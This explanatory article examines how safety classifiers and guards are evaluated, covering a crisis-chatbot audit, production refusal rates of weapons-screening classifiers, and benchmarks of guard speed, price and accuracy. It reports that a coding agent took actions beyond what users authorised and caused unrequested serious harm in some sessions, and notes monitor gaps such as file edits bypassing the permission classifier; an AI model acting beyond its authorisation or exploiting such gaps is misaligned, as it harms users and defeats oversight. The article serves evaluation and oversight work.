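Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. But those 800 include 264 in which clinicians found no risk and 456 that clinicians never read because the classifier had already flagged them. The methods section defines the main measure as a share of clinician-confirmed cases. Clinicians confirmed risk in the remaining 80 conversations, so the rate by that definition is 3.8%. If all 456 unread conversations were also genuine cases, the rate would be 3 of 536, or 0.6%.

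The classifier alone did much worse than the whole product. It missed 80 confirmed cases, which is about 15% of the cases in this group even if all 456 cases it flagged were genuine. The conversational model made up for most of these misses. For example, one user had a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and the strength of the urge. The classifier did not flag the coded messages, but the conversational model interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources.

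### What does a bound of 0.5% exclude?

The judge may also have missed cases, so clinicians read a random sample of 600 of the 20,000 conversations without knowing what the judge or classifier had decided. They found risk in six (1.0%), and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600 conversations, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.5% on the share of all conversations in which a user is at risk and Ash doesn't offer crisis resources.

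The 0.5% bound is a share of all conversations, not of those in which someone is at risk. If 100 of 20,000 conversations involved a person at risk and the product missed every one, the missed cases would make up 0.5% of all conversations, which the bound alone does not exclude. If only 0.2% of conversations involved risk, a random sample of 600 would contain none of them about 30% of the time. With such a sample, a chatbot that never mentioned a crisis line would get the same bound as Ash.

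The sample provides some direct evidence on at-risk users, but only from six people. With no misses among the six, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 39%. Lowering the bound to 5% would take about 60 at-risk conversations without a miss, and at a prevalence of 1% the clinicians would have to read about 6,000 conversations to find them.

The judge also flagged all six cases, along with five of the other 594 conversations. From this, Stamatis and colleagues estimate that between 3 and 5.5 of the full 20,000 conversations were failures. The upper figure assumes that the judge detects only 54% of cases, the lower end of the 95% interval for its sensitivity. However, Ash had detected all six of these cases itself. The estimate depends most on the cases Ash missed, and a language-model judge may also be more likely to miss those.

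Even with these limits, the audit provides evidence that the paper's benchmarks could not. Ash and the six general-purpose models it was compared with all scored close to 100% on two of the four. The random sample is the most useful part of the audit because it was chosen without a detector. The transcripts are private, though, so outsiders can't relabel them, and users who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who don't.

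### Developers' measurements on production traffic

A developer can also run a classifier in *shadow deployment*, where it scores real traffic but its verdicts don't affect users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a shadow deployment at Anthropic of a system that screens conversations with the chatbot Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over a month from December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

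When harm is this rare, the flag rate is also an upper limit on the false-positive rate, because a classifier can't raise more false alarms than flags. The company can therefore say, without reading any conversations, that the system wrongly flags at most about 5 in 10,000 benign queries. But it can't infer precision or recall from the flag rate. A 0.05% flag rate could come from a perfect classifier, if 0.05% of traffic were harmful, or from a useless one that flagged only benign queries.

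Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with 0.38% for the first version of the system. The earlier figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which reported the increase in refusal rate on 5,000 randomly sampled conversations. An increase of 0.38 percentage points is a net of about 19 more refused conversations, and Anthropic describes it as not statistically significant. The 0.38% also counts additional refusals per conversation, whereas the 0.05% counts flags per query.

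A fairer comparison is within the newer paper, which also gives production rates for three other designs:

| System | Production queries refused |
|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then a larger classifier | 0.050% |

By this measure, the final system refuses about a third less than the earlier design and slightly more than the other two, though the systems did not all protect the same version of Claude. The first two systems in the table had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and they refused 0.073% and 0.038% in production, so the WildChat rate was within a factor of three of the production rate.

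In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, which clears nearly all of it. These cleared conversations form a middle band between those the probe didn't flag and those the larger classifier did. Anthropic could have people read a random sample of them to find harmful exchanges that the probe flagged but the larger classifier cleared.

### Misses among an agent's actions

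Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives similar measurements for tool use by Claude Code, a coding agent. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to block a command before it runs. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the false-positive rate was 0.4%. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the classifier missed 17%.

With only 52 actions in the sample, the 95% interval for the 17% miss rate runs from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out actions that nobody noticed, because all 52 come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. If the unnoticed actions are also harder for a classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is higher than 17%.

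*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later Anthropic study of sessions from ordinary users. A model graded the harm in sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These rates cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode than with manual approval, for example, auto mode will look safer in this comparison than it is.

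When real harmful items are scarce, evaluators can plant them. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Because there were so many trials, the sampling error on the 89% is only about two points. But the result applies to commands like the planted ones, and most of the misses Anthropic examined among the 52 real actions were subtler. In those misses, the classifier usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The classifier also missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, which Anthropic warns should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic.

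Outsiders can't check any of the production figures because only the company has the traffic, but they can test the product on their own tasks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* did this with 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic reports, partly because some file edits never reach the classifier. Such a test can reveal a gap in coverage but can't show how often users run into it.

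### Speed and price

Outsiders can also compare classifiers on practical grounds. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, measured detection, false positives, delay and price for 33 systems, up from the 28 that Waibl and colleagues list in an earlier abstract. None of the three sells guards. These are the systems with the best detection of harmful chatbot answers:

| System | Harmful flagged | Benign flagged | Seconds per item | Price per 1,000 items |
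|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $0.014 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict mode | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.086 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $0.950 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 | $0.107 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 | $0.243 |

GPT-5.2 and Qwen3Guard detect about the same share of harmful answers, but GPT-5.2 takes almost nine times as long and costs eleven times as much. When harm is rare, nearly all of this time and money is spent checking harmless answers. At a million answers a day, GPT-5.2 would cost $950 a day and Qwen3Guard $86.

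Of the benchmark results, delay and price are the closest to what an operator would see in deployment, because they depend on text length and the computer that runs the model, and hardly at all on how common harm is. The exact values would still differ. Waibl and colleagues timed online services from a single machine in the United States, excluded network time for the models they ran themselves, and sent items one at a time. Processing items in batches would reduce Qwen3Guard's price from $0.086 to $0.011. An operator can measure both delay and price on its own traffic without labels.

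The detection and false-positive rates describe a test set of 1,000 harmful answers and 300 benign ones, from which the researchers deliberately left out borderline content. Qwen3Guard raised no false alarms on the 300 benign answers, which gives an upper bound of 1% on its false-positive rate. Running the test five times doesn't lower this bound, because the items were the same each time. If 0.1% of answers in deployment were harmful, Qwen3Guard's precision could be anywhere from 9% to 100%.

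A Mistral-family language model also wrote the answers in this set, which could favour Ministral, a model from the same family. In an early run on prompts, a Ministral model scored a suspiciously high 97%. Its score dropped to 94% after another model paraphrased the synthetic prompts, while the other systems' scores hardly changed. Waibl and colleagues paraphrased the synthetic answers too.

The jailbreak part of the benchmark is even less like ordinary traffic, because its benign items are harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak techniques, which few ordinary users would send. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95% of the jailbreaks but also flagged 82% of these benign items. Waibl and colleagues say the benchmark does not cover real deployment traffic.

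### Estimating errors without reading the content

Some operators have promised customers that nobody will read their data, so they can't label a sample of it. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a Microsoft study, tested whether a second model can estimate a guard's errors in that situation. The second model takes an item and the guard's verdict as input and predicts whether the verdict is right. It is trained only on public labelled data.

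The researchers used three open guards and 13 public datasets, holding out each dataset in turn. The best approach was to show GPT-5.4 ten labelled examples and ask for its opinion:

| Guard | Guard's own accuracy | Accuracy of GPT-5.4's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B) | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard (20B) | 69% | 83% |

When there are only two labels, predicting whether a verdict is right is the same task as predicting the label. An operator who reversed every verdict that GPT-5.4 rejected would get exactly the accuracy in the last column. The method is therefore equivalent to having a stronger model classify each case again, and it cannot detect mistakes that both models make.

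GPT-5.4 gave only yes-or-no answers. Smaller models that the researchers trained also gave probabilities, but these were poorly calibrated on unfamiliar data, with a calibration error of 0.206 at best. If an operator averaged such probabilities and got 90%, the guard's true accuracy could easily be 70%. Faulkner and colleagues therefore advise against using the method to estimate overall accuracy.

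They recommend using it to rank decisions. An operator that accepts only the verdicts the second model rates most reliable, and tolerates errors in 10% of them, can keep 24% to 36% of all verdicts, depending on the guard. The rest could go to a stronger automated system. But where harm is rare, a guard that flags nothing would have an error rate far below 10%.

The test data also contain far more attacks than normal traffic does. Only one of the 13 datasets, OpenOrca, is purely benign. It is one of the two on which GPT-5.4 did not improve on Granite Guardian, probably because the guard already made few errors there. For settings where even a machine may not read the content, the second model was given only a scrambled numerical representation of the text. It could then keep 14% of one guard's verdicts at the 10% error level and under 2% of the others'. An operator in such a setting would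 learn more by asking some users for permission to read their conversations, as Slingshot did.

### What should an evaluation report state?

A reader who wants to apply someone else's results needs at least the following:

- The source of the benign items, and whether anyone chose them to be difficult. In strict mode, Alibaba's Qwen guard flagged none of the benign answers in BELLS-O but 46% of the benign items in Harsh and colleagues' benchmark.
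- The prevalence behind every precision figure, where that number comes from, and whether it refers to messages, conversations or users.
- The threshold, the data used to set it, and the error rate it was meant to achieve. For a guard with a middle label such as "controversial", the report should say how that label counts.
- Both error rates for each domain separately, with the number of items behind each rate and a 95% interval.
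- How reviewers selected the items they read, who labelled them, and whether those people work for the developer.

A short paragraph can report the error rates of an imaginary crisis classifier: "Two clinicians from outside the company labelled a random sample of 40,000 messages sent to our service in September. They found 80 messages from people in crisis (0.2%). We had set the threshold on August traffic to flag 0.1% of benign messages. In September, the classifier missed 12 of the 80 crisis messages (15%, interval 9% to 24%) and flagged 48 of the 39,920 other messages (0.12%, interval 0.09% to 0.16%), so 59% of its flags were correct."
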